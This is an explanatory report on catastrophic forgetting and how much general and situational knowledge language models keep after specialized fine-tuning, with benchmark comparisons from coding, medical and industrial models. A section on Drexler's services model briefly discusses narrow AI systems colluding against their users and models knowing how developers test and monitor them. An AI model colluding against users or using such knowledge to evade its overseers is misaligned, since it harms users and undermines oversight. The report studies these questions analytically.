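# How much general and situational knowledge a language model keeps after specialized fine-tuning

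## What specialization changes and what it means to keep knowledge

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers usually train it first on a very broad collection of writing, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks so that it does a particular job well. A model fine-tuned mainly for one task or field is a specialized model. Specialized models write software, answer medical questions, score the answers of other models and steer robot arms. Neural network researchers have long asked how much of the general model's knowledge survives specialization. The answer also matters for AI safety, where some arguments depend on what a narrow system does not know.

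In March 2026, the software company Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model. Cursor built it by further training Kimi K2.5, an openly released general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the result as specialized "entirely on coding ability". According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. A customer could easily conclude from these facts that Composer 2 now knows little besides programming.

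Composer 2's specialization in coding doesn't show that it lost general knowledge. Cursor rewarded the model for good code, and nothing in the training rewarded it for forgetting facts such as the date of the French Revolution. It might have forgotten some as a side effect, but the published scores can't show whether it did, because all three benchmarks in the results table test software work. On CursorBench, the company's in-house test, accuracy rose from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7% when Cursor ran both models.

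### Where a model's knowledge sits

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion of them and uses about 32 billion to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights are arranged in a stack of layers. The model turns each incoming token into a list of numbers, then each layer uses its weights to transform the list and passes the result to the next. The last layer's output becomes a probability for every possible next token. The lists computed along the way are the model's activations. Weights normally stay the same during and between conversations, while activations exist only for the text being processed.

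Pretraining, the first and longest stage, sets the weights. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the actual next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log p(next token | tokens so far). An optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After enough text, the model can finish a sentence about where a band played its first concert. It learns such facts without being instructed to store them, because predicting the right name lowers the loss. The fact has no separate place in the model, since the weights that help produce it also help with grammar, arithmetic and many other facts.

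Pretraining produces a base model. Most further training takes one of three forms, and Cursor used all of them. Continued pretraining keeps the next-token loss but changes the text, in Cursor's case to a large mix dominated by code. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on worked examples of the job, and Cursor did a short phase of it on targeted coding tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model has no target text and instead makes several attempts at a problem. A scoring procedure rates the attempts, in Cursor's case for correctness, succinctness and sound engineering, and the update makes the better ones more probable.

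Cursor let reinforcement learning change every weight, whereas methods such as low-rank adapters freeze the original weights and learn a small addition to them. The updates were still small. For a model with a trillion parameters, the difference between the weights at one training step and the next compressed to a few gigabytes. Training could still have overwritten much of what the model knew, because that figure covers only one step and the weights may have drifted much further over the whole run. Even a small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

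### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. The idea comes from connectionism, the study of small neural networks as models of the mind, and especially from a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within one to five passes through the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and after 15 the network got none of the old sums right. People forgot more gradually in the earlier experiments used for comparison, where they learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

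French traces the collapse to the shared weights. A network that has learned one set of patterns has found weights that work for that set, and learning a second set changes them to values that may be useless for the first. Even a small change can do great harm, because performance often doesn't vary smoothly with the weights. French describes "weight cliffs", places where a tiny change in the weights wrecks what the network had learned.

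Frequent citations of the 1989 result make its relevance to language models seem clearer than it is. The addition network had learned only 17 sums. French also reports work by McRae and Hetherington in which interference disappeared when a network was first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain, and *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* likewise treats such pretraining as a way to eliminate the problem. Language is highly structured, and base models have already been pretrained on it. However, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of much later networks, still finds that they almost completely lack the human ability to add skills without damaging old ones. Based on the early work, a base model already trained on a lot of code would probably lose less from training on more code than from learning to emit motor commands, but this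 is only a guess and needs to be measured on real models.

### Shown, reachable and encoded knowledge

The connectionists also noticed that "forgotten" is ambiguous. The 1989 test counted an item as lost if the network's output was too far from the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old items. It often relearned them very quickly, which suggests that much of the learning remained. French adds that later work found deeper forgetting than this, so neither measure can replace the other.

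Suppose a base model can correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club), and an insurer then fine-tunes the model to sort claims. If the fine-tuned model still answers correctly when someone asks the question in an ordinary way, the fact is *shown* knowledge.

If the claims model names the wrong club or replies with a claims category, the questioner can paste in the start of an encyclopedia article about the band, cut off just before the club's name, or ask the model to reason before answering. A more invasive option is to retrain it briefly on ordinary questions and answers that never mention Oasis or the club. If the model then names the Boardwalk, the fact was *reachable*. Had the retraining included the answer, a correct response wouldn't show that the claims model had kept it. Researchers call a drop in shown knowledge spurious forgetting when the model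 still stores the knowledge and has only lost access to it.

Suppose, finally, that neither prompting nor brief retraining recovers the fact. A researcher can still record the model's activations as it reads sentences placing the first gig at various clubs, then apply a linear probe, a simple classifier trained here on true and false sentences about other bands. If the probe picks out the Boardwalk, and does as well on enough other facts that luck can't explain it, the fact is *encoded*. This is a weak sense of keeping knowledge, because information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model writes.

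The gap between shown and reachable knowledge is large even in models that haven't been specialized. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using several tests for each fact. It counts a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it more often than not when given the text that originally preceded it. This is measured by prompting alone, so "encoded" corresponds to reachable knowledge and not to what a probe finds. The paper counts a fact as known only if the model usually answers all four of a set of questions correctly. In its version of the Oasis example, two questions ask for the club given the band and two ask for the band given the club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the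 facts that they had encoded but did not directly know.

The definitions explain some of that gap, since one success in two tries is enough for "encoded" and one failure in four rules out "known". They don't explain all of it, because the same definitions were applied to popular and obscure facts, and the best models differed between the two groups by only a few percentage points in what they encoded but often by more than 25 points in what they could recall. So a specialized model that fails to name the Boardwalk may have failed before fine-tuning too. The failure counts as forgetting only if the base model answered correctly when asked the same question in the same way.

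### Knowledge about AI and about oneself

One region of a model's knowledge gets separate attention in safety research. Situational knowledge is knowledge about AI systems, their developers and their training, and about the model itself and the setting it runs in. The usual starting point is a definition of the stronger notion of situational awareness by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*. On their account a model is situationally aware if it

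- knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it,
- can recognize which of those stages it is currently in, and
- holds this knowledge as knowledge about itself.

They explain the last condition with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication for a serious illness, but he doesn't take it because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could have detailed knowledge of how companies run safety tests on language models without connecting it to the prompt it is given.

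In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) emphasize a model's skill at identifying which abstract knowledge applies to itself and its context, and then acting on that knowledge. They found that an early GPT-4 answered 85% of a set of hard questions about topics such as its architecture and training. Those answers showed knowledge in response to direct questions, but their main concern was with models that use such facts without being asked about them.

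The two halves of situational knowledge, about AI in general and about the model itself, probably come from different stages of training, so specialization can affect them differently. Pretraining text includes papers, code and news about language models, so a base model can learn how the industry works. But predicting human documents does not reward a model for describing itself accurately, whereas fine-tuning a chat assistant on human feedback does. Berglund and colleagues thought in 2023 that base models at the level of GPT-3 met neither of the last two conditions on their list, and they left open whether pretraining or fine-tuning would matter more in later models. A model fine-tuned only to sort claims may never learn to describe itself, but could still have everything it learned about AI in pretraining.

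Their experiment shows that a model can fail to apply a fact it has just learned. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one named Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked the model to respond as Pangolin, using a prompt that didn't mention German. When the training data only repeated each description, accuracy was about 0%. The model began to succeed when the data included paraphrases. Because the prompt named the chatbot to imitate, the experiment tests whether a stored fact can guide behaviour, but not whether the model can recognize itself, which is harder.

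### Why it matters for AI built as services

Much of the interest in what narrow systems know goes back to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, rather than a single agent with goals of its own. General intelligence would be a property of the whole collection. Part of the appeal is that people can identify some of what a service does not know without understanding its internals. Information that never entered a system in training or use cannot turn up in its outputs, and abilities far from its task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent". Competition also discourages off-task abilities, because they waste time and capacity. In arguing that question-answering systems could be kept from colluding against their users, Drexler added that designers would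 naturally give each system the information for its own problem and typically leave out knowledge of general circumstances.

Although parts of Drexler's proposal depend on ignorance, one section argues that a system can have a narrow task without having narrow knowledge. Drexler's example is machine translation. A translator only turns one string of text into another, but it does this better if it knows about sports, chemistry, history and human motives. The same applies to Composer 2, which has to make sense of terse bug reports written by people.

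Drexler's 2019 report envisioned specialized systems for specialized services. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that one general technology had instead turned out to provide many of those services, with fine-tuning and prompts supplying the focus. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a sympathetic critique, gives the economic reason. If automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would work through the tasks slowly, but if a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost $1 billion, nobody would start from scratch again. Problems in the base model might then carry over to everything built on it. However, according to the critique, developers will probably compress their specialized models to save running costs, which might remove some unneeded knowledge. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent restatement,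 Drexler looks forward to systems that keep knowledge in explicit, updatable stores outside the model's parameters, which would make it easier to control what each service can access.

The premise of the argument from absent information is false for services fine-tuned from a general model, because the model received the information during pretraining. The argument then depends on the hope that optimizing for one task will remove the rest, which has to be tested. The translation argument holds either way. The argument about collusion is more vulnerable, and whether a model remembers the Boardwalk hardly matters to it. A claims model that had forgotten every band in Manchester but could still describe how AI companies test and monitor their models would have kept the sort of general knowledge that Drexler expected designers to leave out.

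## Benchmark scores before and after further training

The most direct way to find out what a model loses in specialized fine-tuning is to ask it the same questions before and after. Researchers usually use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and report the average accuracy. MMLU, one of the most widely used, consists of four-option exam questions on subjects from astronomy to world religions.

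A model can forget things during fine-tuning without its average score changing. Suppose it answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before fine-tuning, and afterward gets 150 of those wrong but 150 others right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the new correct answers don't help someone who relied on the ones it lost.

### Counting lost and gained answers

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing models question by question. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions a model got right before the training and wrong after it. Backward transfer, BT, is the share it got wrong before and right after. The change in average accuracy is BT − F, so the average stays the same when the two are equal, even if both are large.

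Some of these flips are luck, because a model can guess the right option before training and the wrong one afterwards. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. Random picking produces k − 1 wrong answers for every right one. A model with accuracy a gets 1 − a of the questions wrong, so it must have guessed right on about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of them. Multiplying that share by the error rate after training gives the expected forgetting from luck alone:

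F_chance = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) × (1 − a_post)

Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the raw figure and replace any negative result with zero:

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

They correct backward transfer in the same way, and the amount to subtract turns out to be the same.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and the model gains no new correct answers. Then F is 10%, F_chance is (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 2%, and F_true is 8%. The paper gives F_true as about 6% here, which doesn't match its own formula. In the earlier example, where the model loses 15% of the answers and gains another 15%, F_chance is (0.3/3) × 0.3 = 3% and F_true is 12%, even though accuracy stays at 70%.

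The correction is probably too small. If a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test, guesses the rest, and learns and forgets nothing between two attempts, it scores about 70% both times. Of the 10% of questions that it guessed correctly at first, it will miss three quarters on the second attempt, so F is 7.5%. The formula removes only 3%, because it uses the model's 30% error rate on all questions instead of its 75% error rate on guesses. It would count the other 4.5% as forgetting.

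Real models seem to be less erratic than this imaginary one. Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times, then recounted using only questions on which pairs of runs agreed both before and after training. The results were close to the corrected figures. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that they suspect barely changed during its extra training, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. This gives a rough idea of the noise for a strong model. Weaker models guess more, so differences of two or three points between them don't mean much.

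### What the released models lost

The study compares almost 30 combinations of model and training with the models their developers started from. The questions come from 12 public benchmarks, divided into close to 100 smaller tests, and the final version adds six sets of free-response mathematics problems. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10%, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above 20%.

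The table shows some of their overall results as percentages of all questions. "Known before" is the starting accuracy after removing lucky guesses, so it is the most the model could forget. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Further training | Model | Known before | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
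| Continued pretraining, code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Continued pretraining, maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
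| Light reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model | s1.1 32B | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Heavy reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model | OpenThinker2 32B | 74.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Heavy reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model | Nemotron code reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Continued pretraining gives the cleanest comparison, because both models are base models and receive the same kind of prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder is also the closest match in the study to the first stage of Composer 2's training. The 7B version's score, corrected for guessing, fell from 60.4% to 57.6%. The model lost 7.6% of the answers and gained 6.2%. Training on mathematics caused a larger loss. In a group of subjects that includes history, law and geography, the model had 74% of the answers before this training, and Qwen2.5-Math lost 20 of those 74 percentage points.

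Instruction tuning trains a base model on requests paired with good responses so that people can talk to it. It caused about as much forgetting as continued pretraining on code but more backward transfer, especially in mathematics, where the general Qwen models gained 16 to 19 points on multiple-choice questions. Harmon and colleagues think the tuned models mostly became better at using knowledge they already had. However, the comparison is less controlled because the base models saw worked examples in the prompt, while the tuned models received only instructions and reasoned step by step. On MMLU, the base models answered without reasoning. Some of the flips may therefore come from the change in how the researchers asked the questions.

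Reasoning training teaches a model to write out long working before it answers. When developers applied it to base models, forgetting was usually low, but Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B lost 21% of the answers, out of the 50% that its base model had known. Scores on free-response mathematics rose by about 50 points for four of the five models.

Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on only a small dataset produced large gains in the trained skill with little forgetting. The two 32B versions of LIMO, which were trained this way, improved by more than 30 points on free-response mathematics, with about 3% forgetting overall.

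Heavy reasoning training had no such consistent effect. OpenThinker2, trained on a broad mix, forgot 2.9%, while the Nemotron models, trained to reason about code, forgot 15–18%. OpenMath2, an 8B mathematics model, did worst, losing 28.8% of the answers out of the 54.5% known before training. The paper lists it among models trained from an instruction-tuned model, but its tables give the starting scores of the Llama base model. Harmon and colleagues suggest that broad training data protect knowledge by repeatedly exposing the model to it. Their evidence fits this, but the models also differ in size, starting point and amount of training. They found no systematic difference between supervised and reinforcement learning, but for the same reason this doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

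Phan, Yang and colleagues report in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that open reasoning models get worse at core abilities such as perception. They attribute the decline to long reinforcement learning with nothing in the objective to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

### Which knowledge suffered, and what size changed

Harmon and colleagues grouped the tests and found the largest losses in "Culture" and "Knowledge". After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 25% of the answers in Culture and 21% in Knowledge, compared with 8% in liberal arts and 6% in science and technology. QwQ-32B lost 16% in Culture but only 3% in liberal arts and 2% in science and technology.

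The names of these groups are broader than the tests in them. Culture contains two tests, one on judging whether sentences about sports are plausible and one on recommending films. Knowledge includes two MMLU subjects, "global facts" and "miscellaneous", but also tests of counting objects and reading comprehension. Most of what people normally call general knowledge, such as world history, geography, law, biology and medicine, is in the liberal arts and science groups, where losses were usually smaller. The researchers also grouped tests partly because they showed similar patterns of forgetting, which makes the differences between groups look larger.

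These results are only indirect evidence about situational knowledge. The most relevant questions are those in MMLU on machine learning and computer security, and a model could answer all of them without knowing which company built it or how that company tests its models.

Larger models generally forgot less. With the light s1.1 reasoning training, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7B to 5.3% at 14B and 3.9% at 32B. With continued pretraining on code, the raw figures show little trend, at 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% for models from 3B to 32B. But the larger models knew more before this training, and as a share of what each model had known, the loss fell steadily from about 13% in the smallest to 9% in the largest.

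### Right answers in the wrong form

A model can lose marks by giving a correct answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. Specialized models are especially prone to this, because fine-tuning changes how they reply as well as what they can do.

When Harmon and colleagues gave base models a chat-style prompt with no worked examples, the code-trained Qwen2.5-Coder versions seemed to have forgotten a great deal. The outputs suggested that some answers were present but hard to score. A code model asked who was president of the US might answer and then continue into a block of code, often containing more answers, so a program couldn't easily tell which one to mark. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared once the prompt included a few worked examples, and the recovered answers were what this report earlier called reachable knowledge.

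Models trained to reason about code behaved in similar ways. Some assigned the correct option to a variable and then printed the variable, while others answered with a number when the options were numbers and the instructions called for a letter. A scoring program that looks for "Answer: B" would mark these responses wrong, so a model that answered geography questions this way could appear to have forgotten geography even if it knew the answers.

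For the final version of the paper, the researchers had another language model check whether each response matched the correct answer. This shrank the outliers, notably Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, but didn't change the overall pattern, so format failures explain only part of the measured forgetting. The published tables probably don't include the correction, since Harmon and colleagues printed the same figures for these models in an October 2025 preprint that doesn't describe this check. If the tables are uncorrected, the 17.7% for the Nemotron model overstates how much knowledge it lost.

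Rereading the responses can't recover an answer the model never gave. A model that produces repetitive or multilingual text instead, as Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes did, may still have the fact stored, but checking would take a different prompt or some retraining. Harmon and colleagues accept that even F_true may measure a failure to elicit knowledge rather than a loss of it. Gains call for the same caution, since a model that has only learned to end with a clear answer letter will seem to have learned new facts.

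Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used a set of benchmarks called CapTrack to test a range of training methods on models with up to 80 billion parameters. They too found pronounced changes in the models' robustness and default behaviour as well as in their knowledge. Instruction tuning caused the largest relative changes. Preference optimization, which trains a model towards the answers that people or other judges prefer, caused smaller changes and sometimes restored part of what had been lost.

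### Why earlier experiments found heavier forgetting

These mostly modest losses conflict with a well-known earlier result. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found substantial forgetting in every model they tested, and it seemed to get worse as models got larger. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks in a row, using only the current task's data at each stage: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate and writing headlines.

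They measured forgetting as the fall in a score divided by the starting score, averaged over the tests and over the five stages. On MMLU, this came to 9.5% for the smallest version of a model called BLOOMZ and 18.4% for the largest. The raw scores suggest a simpler reading of the trend:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.2% | 23.8% |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 28.7% | 24.5% |
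| BLOOMZ 3B | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA 7B | 37.3% | 24.1% |

Random guessing on MMLU scores 25%. With a correction for guessing, the smallest BLOOMZ model could answer only about 3% of the questions before further training, and the largest about 11%. If both had lost all of that knowledge and answered at random, their scores would have fallen by 8% and 24% of their starting values. The larger model's score would have dropped more only because it started further above 25%. Luo and colleagues mention this explanation, which means their MMLU results can't show that larger models retain less of their knowledge.

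LLaMA 7B scored well above chance on MMLU before further training, but its score afterward showed no sign of the knowledge that MMLU tests. The largest BLOOMZ model's reading comprehension score fell from 48.8% to 33.1%. mT0, which has a different architecture, ended at 20% on MMLU. A model that had only forgotten the answers should have scored about 25% by guessing, so this result suggests that lost knowledge was not the only problem.

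Part of the conflict therefore comes from weak models and a measure that exaggerates the effect of size. Much of the rest probably comes from the training. Luo and colleagues made three passes over narrow data alone. When they mixed in 10,000 general instructions, LLaMA kept more of its knowledge. Its score on MMLU's humanities questions fell from 34.7% to about 30%, compared with 26.8% after training on the narrow tasks alone. Mixing in data from earlier training, or data that resembles it, is called replay.

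Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, studied models that developers had chosen to release. Developers often use broader data, and they have reason to check general benchmarks and drop versions that do badly. The sample may therefore leave out many of the worst cases of forgetting. It shows what models can retain when developers take these precautions, which Luo and colleagues did not.

Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general replay data. They made one pass over the mixture, with a learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights) one-twentieth of the one Luo and colleagues used. The original model averaged 39.0 across four general benchmarks, and the fine-tuned versions averaged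 between 35.9 and 39.2, depending on the source of the general data.

The best result came from data that resembled the model's original instruction tuning. Ding and Wang didn't have the original data, so they gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write the request. Three models, including the original, then wrote candidate answers, and the researchers kept the answers those models rated highest. With this data in the training mixture, accuracy on hard mathematics problems stayed at 23.3%, but it dropped to 15.4% with one public dataset instead, even though general data still made up most of the mixture.

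Every run used a mixture, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have forgotten if trained on medical questions alone. The scores are also averages, so the 39.2 could hide losses offset by gains, like those Harmon and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Coder. Still, the insurer in the earlier example fine-tunes its model only on claims, which is closer to what Luo and colleagues did than to what a large developer does. Unless it trains very lightly or adds general data, it should expect the model to answer noticeably fewer general questions correctly than before.

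## Released models for medicine, industry and other fields

An insurer that wants to know what general knowledge its claims model might lose can look at specialized models that others have already built. There are many for medicine and fewer for law, finance and industry. This evidence is observational, because developers choose the starting model, the data, the learning rate and when to stop training to make a useful product, and they seldom vary one of these at a time. If a medical model answers history questions less accurately than the original did, it is hard to tell which choice was responsible.

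### Medical models and the models they came from

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared ten medical language models with the exact general models they were built from. Model makers often compare a medical model with an unrelated one such as GPT-4, which differs from it in almost every way. The ten medical models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and had been trained further on various mixtures of biomedical articles, clinical guidelines, exam questions and medical conversations.

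Small changes in a prompt can move a model's score, and a layout that suits one model may not suit another, so the researchers chose the prompt for each model separately. They tried up to 110 combinations, pairing up to 11 layouts with 10 sets of worked examples, and kept whichever did best on a separate set of questions. To account for chance, they drew 10,000 random resamples of the test questions for each pair of models and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of those differences excluded zero, and otherwise called it a tie.

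The table gives the medical models' results as percentages of all comparisons. For the last column, the researchers restricted the models' output to the letter of an option.

| Questions | Worked examples | Better | Tied | Worse | Worse, letters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 |
| Clinical notes | 3 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Medical knowledge | 0 | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 | 14.6 |
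| Medical knowledge | 3 | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 | 14.6 |

The most striking row shows 56.7% losses, but it covers only 30 comparisons (ten models on three datasets), with 8 wins, 5 ties and 17 losses. The rows on medical knowledge, which use exam questions and questions about research abstracts, cover more comparisons, and ties are their most common result.

The medical models scored lower partly because of how they answered. On medical knowledge, restricting the output to answer letters cut their losses by more than half. BioMedGPT-LM, a 7-billion-parameter model, lost to its original on every clinical-note dataset when it had no worked examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When restricted to letters, it beat its original on half of them. Answering style could also raise a medical model's score. Clinical Camel beat its original, Llama 2 70B, on seven of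 the eight clinical-note datasets without worked examples, but on none of the three that the researchers could test with examples. Llama 2 70B had never had instruction tuning, while Clinical Camel's training included ordinary chatbot conversations. Much of Clinical Camel's advantage without examples may therefore have come from training in how to respond to a question.

The study suggests that the general models already had much of the medical knowledge that the extra training was supposed to add, perhaps because their pretraining included some of the same articles. All of the questions are medical, so the study doesn't measure what the medical models lost outside medicine.

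The extra training did have some effect. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for a given test, the medical versions won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, but their average advantage was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were still ties.

Newer specialized models may have gained more. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), Google's MedGemma 27B scored higher than the general Gemma 3 27B in 11 of 12 languages on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In English, MedGemma scored 74% and Gemma 68%. But the questions were probably medical, in which case the scores also measure medical knowledge.

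### General scores before and after

Scores from outside the specialty are harder to find. Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) report an unusually detailed set in *Industrial-Instruction*, although theirs was a training experiment and they released the data and code but no finished model. They fine-tuned all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions and answers drawn from 906 Panasonic technical documents, in two separate runs with the same settings. A larger Qwen model wrote the questions for the first run, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them for the second. Accuracy on held-out Panasonic questions rose by 13 to 15 points in both runs.

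The original model scored 72.13% on MMLU. It scored 70.87% after training on the Qwen-written data and 72.08% after training on the Claude-written data. Both runs used the same settings, so the difference probably comes from the data, but some of it could be chance because there was only one run of each.

More than half of the first model's loss came from one subject, "moral scenarios", where accuracy fell from 51.2% to 40.5%. That subject has 895 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, so the model lost 96 correct answers there, out of a net loss of about 177. The questions require moral judgments about short stories and test little factual knowledge. Bakhtiari and colleagues recommend reading the responses to check whether the model had only changed the form of its answers.

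The second model's average also held steady while its scores on individual subjects changed. It gained 8 points on "global facts" and lost more than 5 on public relations. Some of these subjects have only about 100 questions, so changes of this size may be noise. On machine learning, it answered 74 of 112 questions correctly, up from 68, so training on Panasonic's manuals evidently did not displace what it knew about that subject.

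The German medical models come from *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026). The team selected 7.3 million medical documents from a large collection of German web text and trained three instruction-tuned models on them for two passes. It then combined each trained model's weights with those of its original, mainly to restore the ability to follow instructions. The table shows average accuracy on five general tests in German, which cover MMLU's subjects, school science, arithmetic problems and everyday situations.

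| Model | Original | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.7 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70.8 | 68.4 | 70.1 |

Only the two smaller medical models "consistently outperform their base versions" on these tests, although Doll and colleagues make that claim about the medical models in general. The largest model's score on arithmetic problems dropped from 65.0% to 53.8%, and merging raised it only to 56.9%. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 72.0% to 71.3%, and rose to 73.3% after merging. So the largest model lost skill at working through problems but kept nearly all the factual knowledge that MMLU tests.

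The smaller models' gains don't show that medical training improves general knowledge, because the extra text was German as well as medical, and the tests were also in German. In a control run, the team trained Qwen on the same amount of unfiltered German web text, in which fewer than 1% of the documents were medical. Its average on medical questions still rose from 59.1% to 61.7%, nearly half of the improvement that the medical text produced. Training on German text may also have raised the general scores, and German tests can't measure whether a model has become worse at answering questions in English.

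The training had side effects that multiple-choice tests would miss. The team had GPT-4.1 look for faults in 216 answers to medical questions from each model. The original Mistral 7B mixed languages in 12 of its answers, and the merged medical version did so in 207. Qwen didn't develop this problem. Its answers with spelling errors fell from 118 to 41, while Mistral's rose from 85 to 125. Both models became wordier. The medical Mistral might seem badly damaged to someone talking to it, even though its average on the general tests had risen by three points.

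A model's style can also improve before its knowledge does. A follow-up study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 checkpoints of each of eight Qwen models during training on German medical text. GPT-5-mini compared the models' written answers with those of the original models. The improvement in written answers reached 90% of its final size after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for the improvement in accuracy on medical exam questions. Only six models allowed a direct comparison, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Still, the result is a reason not to judge a model's knowledge by how much it sounds like a specialist.

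In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 24,000 questions and answers about German statutes. Both models improved at German legal questions, and the researchers report no noticeable loss of general performance. They trained only low-rank adapters, a milder form of training than the German medical models received.

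There is less evidence from finance. In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned general chat models on financial, legal and medical questions. They report that the models forgot much less when trained on a subset of examples chosen as typical of the field. Like the Panasonic experiment, this suggests that the choice of data within a specialty affects how much a model forgets outside it.

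### Training a specialist from scratch

The Chinese company Baichuan trained its medical model from scratch instead of adapting an existing one. According to its report *Baichuan-M1* (2025), preliminary experiments showed that further training could hardly improve a good general model's medical ability without reducing its general ability. The problem was worst for models that had already been through annealing, a last phase of pretraining in which developers lower the learning rate and often use their best data. Baichuan also argues that medical language and knowledge differ so much from general language and knowledge that adding more medical text or adjusting the learning rate may not be enough.

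The report gives no figures for these experiments, and a company that has paid for pretraining from scratch has a reason to present it as necessary. The German results only partly support the report's claim. The 24-billion-parameter model improved in medicine but got worse at arithmetic, while the two smaller models improved at both.

Drexler's argument from absent information should be strongest for a model trained from scratch, because the developer controls all the training data. Baichuan could have left out most general knowledge, but it trained its model on 20 trillion tokens of general web pages, books, code and medical text in many languages. Its expert-selected medical collection accounted for a little over 1 trillion of these, and it did not greatly increase the medical share during the first 12 trillion tokens. The company explained that "powerful medical capabilities are inseparable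 from strong general capabilities", which is close to what Drexler wrote about translation. Baichuan's choice shows that a developer who controls all the training data may still want a specialist model to have broad knowledge, though it doesn't prove that a good medical model needs all of it.

### What model makers publish

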